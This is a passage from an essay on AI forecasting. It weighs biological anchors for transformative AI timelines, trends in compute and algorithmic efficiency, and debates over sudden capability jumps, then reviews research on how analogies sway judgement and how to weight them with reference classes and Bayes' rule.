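The lifetime anchor is the only one that developers have clearly passed, at least in its simplest form. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Training Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations in 2022, or 2.5 times a human brain's lifetime computation if that is about 10²⁴ operations. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or twenty lifetimes, and that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or five hundred lifetimes. Developers seldom publish these figures, and some later models may have used more.

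PaLM could explain jokes and write simple programs, but it could not do the work of a 32-year-old. A brain's lifetime of computation is therefore not enough by itself, whatever the learning method. This conclusion holds even for high estimates of the brain's computation. Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimates Cotra relied on, thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second was plausible. The top of that range gives 10²⁶ operations over a lifetime, which Grok 4's training also exceeded.

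The models used this computation for different things than a child does, so we can't conclude that brains learn exactly five hundred times as efficiently. Passing the anchor also doesn't mean that AI has surpassed people.

It doesn't refute Cotra either, because she never expected 10²⁴ to be enough. Her median for this anchor was ten thousand times higher, and she gave the anchor little weight. She reasoned that human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also noticed that a low figure would have made transformative AI quite likely with the computation DeepMind had already used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*. These are good reasons to raise the estimate, but they come from engineering, so much of the final value of her most directly biological anchor depends on judgements about machines.

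### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's defence

Yudkowsky, who also criticized surface analogies, rejected biology-inspired timelines altogether in a 2021 essay, calling them a trick that never works. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes the many arguments and counterarguments that followed.

His main objection was that brains and computers use computation in different ways. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects general AI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People can see that comparing power is silly because they know how differently food and electricity work. They know much less about how a brain uses computation, and he thought this ignorance made comparing computation seem more reasonable than it was.

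He also argued that the computation needed for AI depends on how much people know about building it. A developer with no knowledge might have to rerun evolution, while one with enough knowledge might build a machine that needs less computation than a brain. A forecaster would have to know how fast knowledge was growing and how much hardware each advance saved, and no measurement of the brain can provide either. He also mocked the date of 2050, which was thirty years from 2020, by citing "Platt's law", a half-joking rule named after the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put AI thirty years in the future.

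Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, disagreed in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He had already made the case for Cotra's method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. In his view, her report gives a soft upper limit on when AI will arrive, because once somebody can afford to train an enormous brain-sized model, either that will work or somebody will already have found a cheaper way. New methods would make AI arrive earlier than the forecast, which is compatible with an upper limit.

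Reading the report's forecast as an upper limit is only partly right. In one passage that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra says her probabilities are best read as "a rough central estimate", because she thought other obstacles might cancel out the effect of new methods. An upper limit is also easy to defend, since any earlier date is consistent with it.

Karnofsky thought that Moravec deserved more credit too. Most people in 1988 would have said that human-level AI was far off. If it came in the 2030s, a forecast of 2010 to 2020 would have been much closer than theirs, and few people have done better when predicting a technology decades ahead with no plan for building it. But that would not show that Moravec's method was sound. The computers he predicted arrived early, but human-level AI did not, so if his date proves fairly close, it will be because he took AI seriously, not because he measured the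 retina well.

Yudkowsky's own prediction in the essay now looks wrong. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of GPT-4. Nobody has run exactly that experiment, because developers have since changed their training methods. But they kept the basic design, and their models have gone far beyond GPT-4.

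### What went wrong with 2050

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, a change also noted by Stein-Perlman (2022) in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. She now gave a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her main reasons were that she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, she thought that training with short horizons was more likely to be enough, and progress had been surprisingly fast. Her estimate of the brain's computing power was not among the main reasons.

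In 2023 Tom Davidson revised the Bio Anchors model to include a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and this moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared the model's assumptions with what had happened. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses his numbers to explain why the forecast now looks about twenty years too late.

Cotra forecast spending and chip prices well, but her serious mistake was to underestimate progress in algorithms. She expected researchers to get about 30 per cent more out of the same computation each year, whereas Epoch's estimate is 200 per cent. Over five years, efficiency would grow about 4-fold at her rate and 243-fold at Epoch's.

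Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They trained several image-recognition networks until each did as well as AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 68 per cent a year, well short of 200 per cent. Cotra assumed even slower progress because she thought that researchers improved unusually fast on tasks with simple scores, and that a broad task such as transforming the economy would be harder to improve on directly. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found the opposite, with slow progress on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and fast progress on the hard tasks at the frontier.

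Cotra warned that she had done "very little research" into this part of her model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the warning early and complained that a model with so many parts could depend on one or two guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, who also works on AI safety, pointed out that she treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a single number instead of a range, which made the forecast too confident.

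By Epoch's figures, the computation available for training grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and better algorithms make it 3 times as useful each year, so effective computation grows by a factor of about 10.7 a year. When Crox put these figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

The growth rates also change what the anchors mean. Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms, so Grok 4's total has to be multiplied by five years of improvement before anyone compares it with them:

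5 × 10²⁶ × 243 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

This exceeds even her adjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ but is about a thousandfold short of the short-horizon anchor. If growth continued at 10.7 times a year, developers would reach the short-horizon anchor in 2028 and the medium-horizon anchor at the end of 2030. The calculation is rough because a method that saves computation on today's language tasks may not save as much on what a transformative model has to learn.

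Fast growth in effective computation also makes the biology less important. If Cotra's figure for the brain were a thousand times too low, correcting it would delay the forecast date by almost eight years on her assumptions for the years after 2025, when effective computation grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. With growth by a factor of 10.7 a year, the delay would be less than three years. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about the strange anchors at the extremes, which roughly cancel out. Removing them all and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the median.

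The part of the forecast that failed was non-biological. The biological part hasn't been confirmed either, because nobody will know how much computation transformative AI takes until somebody trains one. Astral Codex Ten finds that the anchors match how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but admits that this could be luck. The remaining distance is an impression rather than a measurement, and any other argument that gave a requirement near 10³⁴ would have produced the same dates. Strictly speaking, even the 2052 forecast has not failed, since a 50 per cent chance by that year is compatible with a long wait.

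Astral Codex Ten also gives Yudkowsky partial credit. He expected AI before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better in the meantime. So far the first has happened, though he thought it less likely. The smooth, measurable progress he distrusted has mostly continued.

### From apes to people

Another argument from the brain is that AI could improve suddenly. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages separated six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Yet people have built cities and gone to the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks for catching termites. If a modest change to a brain had such large effects, a modest change to an AI system might too, and the system could go from fairly useful to far more capable than people with little warning.

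Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a 2018 essay that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, and being good at science or technology didn't help them with either. Simple changes could easily have made them much better at inventing things, but evolution wouldn't have selected for those changes until they helped chimpanzees survive or reproduce. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expected them to find the simple improvements early and to build a slightly less useful system before a very useful one. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

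Richard Ngo, another researcher, explained the human jump differently. In a written debate in late 2021, he and Yudkowsky discussed whether it was a guide to AI. Ngo had once found the comparison fairly convincing, but came to think that human progress was sudden partly because of culture. Once people could pass on what they learned, knowledge accumulated over generations. Humans had no earlier intelligent species to learn from, so the change was abrupt. AI systems start with human culture in their training data, and people can do what the systems can't, which should make their effects more gradual.

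Yudkowsky replied that AI has advantages of its own, since a developer can run more and more of an AI system but nobody can connect a thousand brains into a larger one. He also thought Ngo was drawing the wrong lesson from culture. He argued that if human history contained an odd threshold, people should expect the history of AI to contain some too, even if they cannot predict what they will be.

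This reply is hard to test because it does not say where the thresholds are. But the simple version of the argument, in which tripling the size is enough, could have come true many times by now. Training computation tripled between six and seven times from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ operations, to Grok 4. The models became much more capable, but no single tripling made a difference like the one between apes and people. However, training computation is not the same thing as brain size.

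Epoch's Capabilities Index is a better test of smoothness. It puts models on one scale by combining their scores on many benchmarks, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they took different tests. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The leading models in Epoch's figures up to September 2026 include these:

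| Model | Date | Index | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Epoch fits its trend to more models than these four, and finds that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later update puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. A jump like the one from apes to people should appear as several years' progress in a single release. The index shows no such jump, which favours Christiano so far.

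The record supports Christiano's conclusion better than his reasoning. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and much of the model's usefulness is a by-product, as human science was a by-product of selection for survival. Christiano argues that a sudden gain is most likely when the target of optimization changes. Developers changed the target in 2024, when they began to reward models on a large scale for reaching correct answers after long reasoning. Progress sped up at about that time, as one would expect from his argument, although the speed-up was much milder than the human one.

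The index can't settle the matter, because an average over many benchmarks smooths out jumps on any one of them, and equal steps on the scale don't necessarily mean equal steps in what a system can do in the world. Yudkowsky could also argue that AI hasn't yet reached the important threshold. World output has not yet doubled within any four-year period, so Christiano's main prediction is also untested.

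### Right for the stated reason, or by luck

| Forecast | Biological quantity | Step to a date | Outcome | Did the stated reason hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10⁹ bits, from estimates of the brain's storage | Fifty years of work on programming | About 25 years late | No for the storage, yes for teaching instead of programming |
| The Navy, 1958 | None, only the image of an embryo | One year and $100,000 | Decades late | No |
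| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second, scaled up from the retina | Trend in supercomputers | Hardware early, no human-level AI by 2010 | Yes for the hardware, no for what it would do |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, from connections | Price of a $1,000 computer | Hardware late, 2029 still open | No for the hardware |
| Cotra, 2020 | Six estimates of the computation needed for training | Trends in algorithms, prices and spending | Effective computation grew much faster than expected | Yes for spending and prices, no for algorithms, unknown for the anchors |
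| Jump like that from apes to people | Brain three times the size | No date | No jump in the index by September 2026 | Not so far |

Kurzweil could still turn out to be right by luck. If a machine passes his strict test by 2029, it will probably run in a data centre that cost billions of dollars, not on a $1,000 computer. He was too optimistic about prices and did not allow for how much companies would spend, and the two mistakes would have cancelled out.

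Cotra's central idea was that more computation, better used, would bring steady and measurable progress. This has held up well since 2020, although the date she forecast now looks too late. The idea came from experiments on neural networks, and she could have reached it without knowing anything about the brain.

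## How much weight an analogy deserves in a forecast

A comparison can change what people expect even if it gives them no evidence. Psychologists have measured how strongly people respond to analogies, and other researchers have tested whether analogies make forecasts more accurate. Their results help forecasters decide how much a comparison with stem cells or brains should change a forecast about AI.

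### Football players, refugees and crime

Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary college players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. In another study, 42 political science students recommended how to respond to an imaginary international crisis, described with details that hinted at a past war but had no bearing on the decision. In one version refugees fled in boxcars, as in the Second World War, and in another they fled in small boats, as after the Vietnam War. Students who read the boxcar version recommended stronger intervention.

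The groups were small, so these studies are better evidence that irrelevant similarities can sway people than of the size of the effect. But the coaches and sportswriters made the mistake even though they judged players for a living.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. The report described crime to some students as a wild beast preying on the city and to others as a virus infecting it, with identical crime figures. In the beast group, 74 per cent of the proposals were for enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 per cent in the virus group. The rest were for reforms such as better schools. A separate group, asked earlier how they would deal with a real beast or a real virus, said they would hunt the beast and cage or kill it, but would look for the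 source of the virus and try to stop it spreading. The students' answers about crime followed the same pattern.

The effect appeared even when the report called crime a "beast" or a "virus" only once, in its opening sentence. The figures were then 71 and 54 per cent. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also asked people to give a synonym for one of the two words before reading a report that contained neither, and this made no difference to their proposals. That suggests people in the earlier experiments had reasoned from the comparison and were not just reacting to a frightening word. The metaphor also had no effect on what people wanted to investigate when it came in the last sentence of the report, after the facts. Hardly anyone noticed the metaphor's influence. Most students named the statistics as the most influential part of the report, and only 3 per cent named the metaphor.

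*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) later found the same effect when people chose from a list of policies. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reported four follow-up experiments that found no such effect. These experiments added a version of the report that called crime "a problem", and two of them asked for people's views both before and after reading. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever word the report used.

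Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five listed policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated it 59 in 2011 but 37 by 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted neighbourhood watch as reform, they found a small effect in their new data combined with part of the data from Steen and colleagues. They also ran a new experiment with only two options, police patrols and education.

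| Experiment | People who read "beast" or "virus" | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, vivid descriptions | 485 | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% | 17 |
| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment | 697 | 53% | 55% | −2 |
| 2015, combined data, neighbourhood watch as reform | 876 | 34.0% | 29.6% | 4.4 |
| 2015, two options | 521 | 61.0% | 53.4% | 7.6 |

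The reclassification is defensible, because a separate group of people supplied the new ratings. But under the old classification the combined data pointed the other way, so the result depends heavily on how one policy is counted. The experiment with two options avoids this problem, but its effect is less than half the size of those in 2011. In that experiment, the metaphor made a difference of about 8 points, while Republicans and Democrats were 22 points apart.

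*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) did find the beast and virus effect when people answered in their own words. Perhaps metaphors matter more when people come up with an answer than when they choose one from a list, although the 2013 results count against this. The safest conclusion is that a metaphor can move opinions by a few points in some circumstances.

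Politicians' analogies have effects of a similar size. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans, in which a president sometimes justified a foreign policy by comparing the situation to a past event. On average, the comparison raised people's belief that the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It worked better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as the advice of experts. An analogy may therefore persuade people partly because it sounds like a reason, as any other reasonable-sounding argument would.

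### Comparisons with toddlers, tools and thieves

Describing an AI system by analogy can also affect what people think of it after they have used it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had 260 people work with what they believed was an AI agent. A person was actually typing the replies, without knowing how the researchers had described the agent. Some descriptions compared it to someone highly competent, such as a trained professional, and others to someone less competent, such as a toddler.

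People who had expected less of the agent rated it as more usable and were more willing to use it again, although it performed at a human level in both cases. In a further study, however, people were more interested in trying an agent when it was described with a comparison that suggested competence.

People often forecast by extrapolating from their impressions of current systems, and analogies can shape those impressions. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a toddler may be astonished when it writes a competent essay and expect rapid progress. Someone who thinks of it as a professor may notice only the mistakes in the same essay and expect little progress. Neither reaction is a good measure of progress, because the essay is the same in both cases.

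In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected metaphors for AI in more than 12,000 responses from a nationally representative sample of Americans over twelve months. They grouped the responses into 20 common metaphors and used language models to measure how human, warm and competent each response made AI seem. Over the year, the metaphors became 34 per cent more human-like and 41 per cent warmer. Together, the metaphors and these measures accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18 per cent in their willingness to adopt it.

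A survey like this can't show whether the metaphor or the distrust came first. Calling AI a thief may make people trust it less, but an illustrator who has lost work to an image generator probably distrusts AI already and chooses the word "thief" for that reason.

No known experiment has tested whether the stem cell analogy changes anyone's forecast. If its effect resembles that of the crime metaphors, it might shift an estimate by a few points without the reader noticing. People are poor judges of whether a metaphor has influenced them, but a reader can check by writing down a probability before and after reading the argument. Reading the test results before the analogy may also help, since the crime metaphor had no effect when it followed the facts, though that experiment had fewer than 200 people.

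### When past cases improve a forecast

Analogies can help forecasters who use them systematically. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts who relied on their own judgement were right 32 per cent of the time. Random guesses would have been right 28 per cent of the time, according to innovations-report's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, which describes a companion study.

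Other experts listed past cases that resembled the conflict, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the conflict. An administrator then worked out a forecast from these answers. This procedure raised accuracy to 46 per cent. Accuracy was 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have been better forecasters anyway, so the procedure may not account for the whole improvement. Working with others did not improve accuracy.

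In the companion study, experts were no more accurate when they felt confident. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that they were right in 28 per cent of the 68 forecasts they felt confident about and 41 per cent of the 35 they felt unsure about. The numbers are too small to conclude that doubt makes people more accurate, but they give no reason to trust whoever sounds most certain. The same press release mentions earlier work in which role-playing a conflict cut forecasting errors by 47 per cent, so comparison with past cases is not always the best method, even for problems it suits.

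Business researchers have studied how many cases a forecaster should use. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that their outcomes inform a forecast. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested the use of reference classes with private-equity investors, who buy companies to sell them at a profit. Forecasts based on a reference class were better than forecasts based on a few cases the investor already knew well.

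An experiment described in McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* shows what can go wrong without a reference class. Private-equity professionals planned a current investment step by step and estimated its annual return. Their median estimate was about 50 per cent. When they compared the investment with similar ones, they found that their estimate was more than double what those had earned. They promptly lowered their forecasts, according to Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, so they apparently did not think their optimism was justified. Some of it could have been, but McKinsey Quarterly does not report what the investment eventually returned.

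A reference class does not have to treat every case as equally relevant. In their second test, Lovallo and colleagues forecast the revenue of films by a method that took account of how similar each earlier film was, and it did better than standard statistical models. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo explains that people rated how similar a new film seemed to 40 others, after seeing little more than a poster and a line or two of description. The simplest way to use such ratings is a weighted average:

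forecast = Σ (similarity × revenue) / Σ similarity, summed over the earlier films

Suppose three earlier films earned $100 million, $40 million and $10 million, and their similarity ratings are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The similarity-weighted forecast is (90 + 20 + 1) / 1.5, or $74 million. Using only the closest film would give $100 million. According to McKinsey Quarterly, the head of a major film studio said he usually compared a new film with one other and had never used more than two.

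The stem cell is also only one case. A forecaster asking whether specialised AI models will beat general ones could list it with earlier contests between general and specialised technologies. Personal computers replaced dedicated word processors. Phones replaced most pocket cameras and satellite navigation devices, but professional photographers kept their cameras. The more specialised technology won when graphics chips took over the training of neural networks from general-purpose processors. The forecaster would then need to rate how similar the causes in each case are to those in AI. The stem cell would get a low rating, because a company can use copies of one model for many different jobs.

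Whoever draws up the list can still choose the entries that favour one side. Setting the rule for inclusion before looking at the outcomes helps prevent this, as does letting someone who disagrees add cases. Compiling the list need not take long. McKinsey Quarterly reports that Kalev Sepp, a former special-forces officer, assembled 53 past counterinsurgency campaigns in little more than 36 hours to inform American strategy in Iraq.

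McKinsey Quarterly claims that a forecaster can find a reference class even for a groundbreaking invention. Its example is EMI, the music company that introduced the CT scanner in the 1970s and then lost the market to firms with better sales and distribution. EMI might well have anticipated the threat from competitors by studying earlier newcomers to medical equipment, but it could not have learned from them whether CT scanning would work. Similarly, past technologies can inform a forecast of how quickly companies will buy AI products. They are much less useful for predicting what a machine that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work would do, since there has never been one.

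### A worked update

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should move a forecast. The rule uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The last part is the likelihood ratio, which is one probability divided by the other. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, even if it sounds impressive.

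Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance to the claim that specialised models will beat general ones on most paid tasks by the end of 2028. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.) She then hears an apt analogy, such as the comparison between narrow AI and the body's specialised cells. She thinks somebody would have found an analogy this good with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false.

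It is easiest to picture this with 1,000 imaginary worlds. The claim is true in 300 of them, and somebody finds an apt analogy in 270 of those. It is false in the other 700, and somebody finds one in 560. So there are 830 worlds with an apt analogy, and the claim is true in

270 / 830 ≈ 32.5 per cent

of them. The analogy has moved the forecast by two and a half points.

Both probabilities are high because biology is full of examples and people who argue about AI look hard for useful ones. Stem cell biology alone could illustrate opposite results. Because fine-tuning is often reversible, people can compare it to reprogramming, but they could have compared it to differentiation if it had turned out to be permanent.

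The effect of searching can be calculated. Suppose that a particular comparison, chosen in advance, has a 10 per cent chance of seeming apt if the claim is true and a 7 per cent chance if it is false. If it does seem apt, the likelihood ratio is 10/7, and the forecast rises from 30 to 38 per cent. Now suppose that people try 22 such comparisons and mention only one that works. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of finding at least one is

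1 − 0.90²² ≈ 0.90 if the claim is true

1 − 0.93²² ≈ 0.80 if the claim is false

These are the probabilities the forecaster began with. The winning comparison looks as apt as it would if nobody had tried the other 21, but it is much weaker evidence. A reader usually hears only about the winner and has to guess how many others there were.

Direct evidence can have a much larger effect. Suppose that researchers compare specialised and general models on a broad sample of paid tasks, and the general models do better on most of them. The forecaster judges that this result is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. It might, for example, have a probability of 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Starting again from 30 per cent, the result would occur in 60 of the 300 worlds where the claim is true and 420 of the 700 where it is false, and

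60 / 480 = 12.5 per cent

If the forecaster uses both the analogy and the test result, and they are independent, she ends up at about 14 per cent. The starting point matters as well:

| Starting forecast | After the analogy alone | After the test result alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| 30% | 32.5% | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| 50% | 52.9% | 25.0% | 27.3% |

The calculation is exact, but every number in it is a judgement. A reference class can help with the starting forecast. Collins, in *The outside view*, recommends beginning with one and adjusting cautiously for whatever is unusual about the present case. Someone also has to decide what the claim means. "Most paid tasks" could mean most kinds of task or the tasks that earn most of the money, and a specialist could "beat" a general model on quality or on price. If a fine-tuned copy of a general model counts as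 specialised, the claim is much more likely to be true.

The likelihood ratio of three is also open to dispute. The contest results favour general models in programming and mathematics, but specialists have kept their lead in protein structure and weather, and a sample of tasks that left out either group would justify a ratio closer to 1. The forecast would fall to about 18 per cent with a ratio of two, and to about 8 per cent with a ratio of five.

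Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose two general models beat specialists at two programming contests. If each result were counted separately, with a ratio of three against the claim, the forecast would fall from 30 to 4.5 per cent. But both models probably succeeded because of the same improvements in training, so once the first result is known, the second should be little surprise whether or not the claim is true. Analogies overlap in the same way. A comparison with the body's specialised cells is nearly the same as one with its specialised organs, so hearing the second after the first should hardly change the forecast.

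An analogy may reasonably change a forecaster's estimate by much more than two and a half points if she had never considered the possibility it raises. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so somebody has to think of an outcome before evidence can support it. For example, reading about cell differentiation might lead someone to wonder for the first time whether fine-tuning could destroy a model's other abilities, and then to look for test results.

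An analogy might deserve more weight if it was chosen in advance, shares a known cause with AI, and has already led to several correct predictions that people would not otherwise have made. The stem cell analogy does poorly by this standard. Even its most successful prediction, about longer pretraining, came true for a reason that does not apply to cells.

### Signs of misuse

The most common misuse of an analogy is to choose it after reaching the conclusion. Someone who wants to sell a general AI platform can point to the many tissues a stem cell can produce, and someone who wants to ban it can point to tumours. A reader can ask whether the writer held the conclusion before thinking of cells, and whether a different fact about cells would have changed it. If no such fact would have, the analogy is an illustration and should not change the reader's forecast.

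A careless writer also never looks for an opposing analogy. The body's specialised cells might suggest that AI will specialise too, but comparing rats with koalas seems to favour generalists. Rats eat almost anything and live in almost every city, while koalas eat little except eucalyptus leaves and live only where eucalyptus grows. If the two analogies seem about equally apt, they should roughly cancel out, and the reader has to look at AI itself to decide.

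Political leaders make similar mistakes with historical analogies. Blair and colleagues cite Ernest May's 1973 finding that policymakers tend to rely on the first comparison that comes to mind without testing its relevance, and Robert Jervis's complaint that they do not examine several before choosing one. In a crisis, they may not have time to do so. *The Role of Analogies in Crisis Decision Making* describes analogies as shortcuts that end the search for information early, which is sometimes good enough when a decision is due within hours. Someone forecasting what AI will be like in 2028 has more time and can look up a few experiments before relying on an analogy.

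The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* points out that using an analogy also means deciding that the differences do not matter. Critics of concessions to Russia over Ukraine have invoked the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler, but Nazi Germany, unlike Russia, had no nuclear weapons. A careful writer names the most important difference and explains why the conclusion still holds. With cells and AI, that difference is usually in how they can be copied, and an argument that never mentions it is probably unreliable.

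Some people keep using an analogy after better evidence is available. For example, a writer who still cites liver cells to argue that fine-tuning is permanent is ignoring the retraining experiments.

Uneven standards are harder to spot, because each argument can look reasonable by itself. A sceptic may dismiss the brain as a guide to what machines will achieve because computers are not brains, then cite the years a child needs to grow up as a reason to expect slow progress. An enthusiast may do the reverse. Either could be right about AI, but the differences between brains and computers count against both comparisons.
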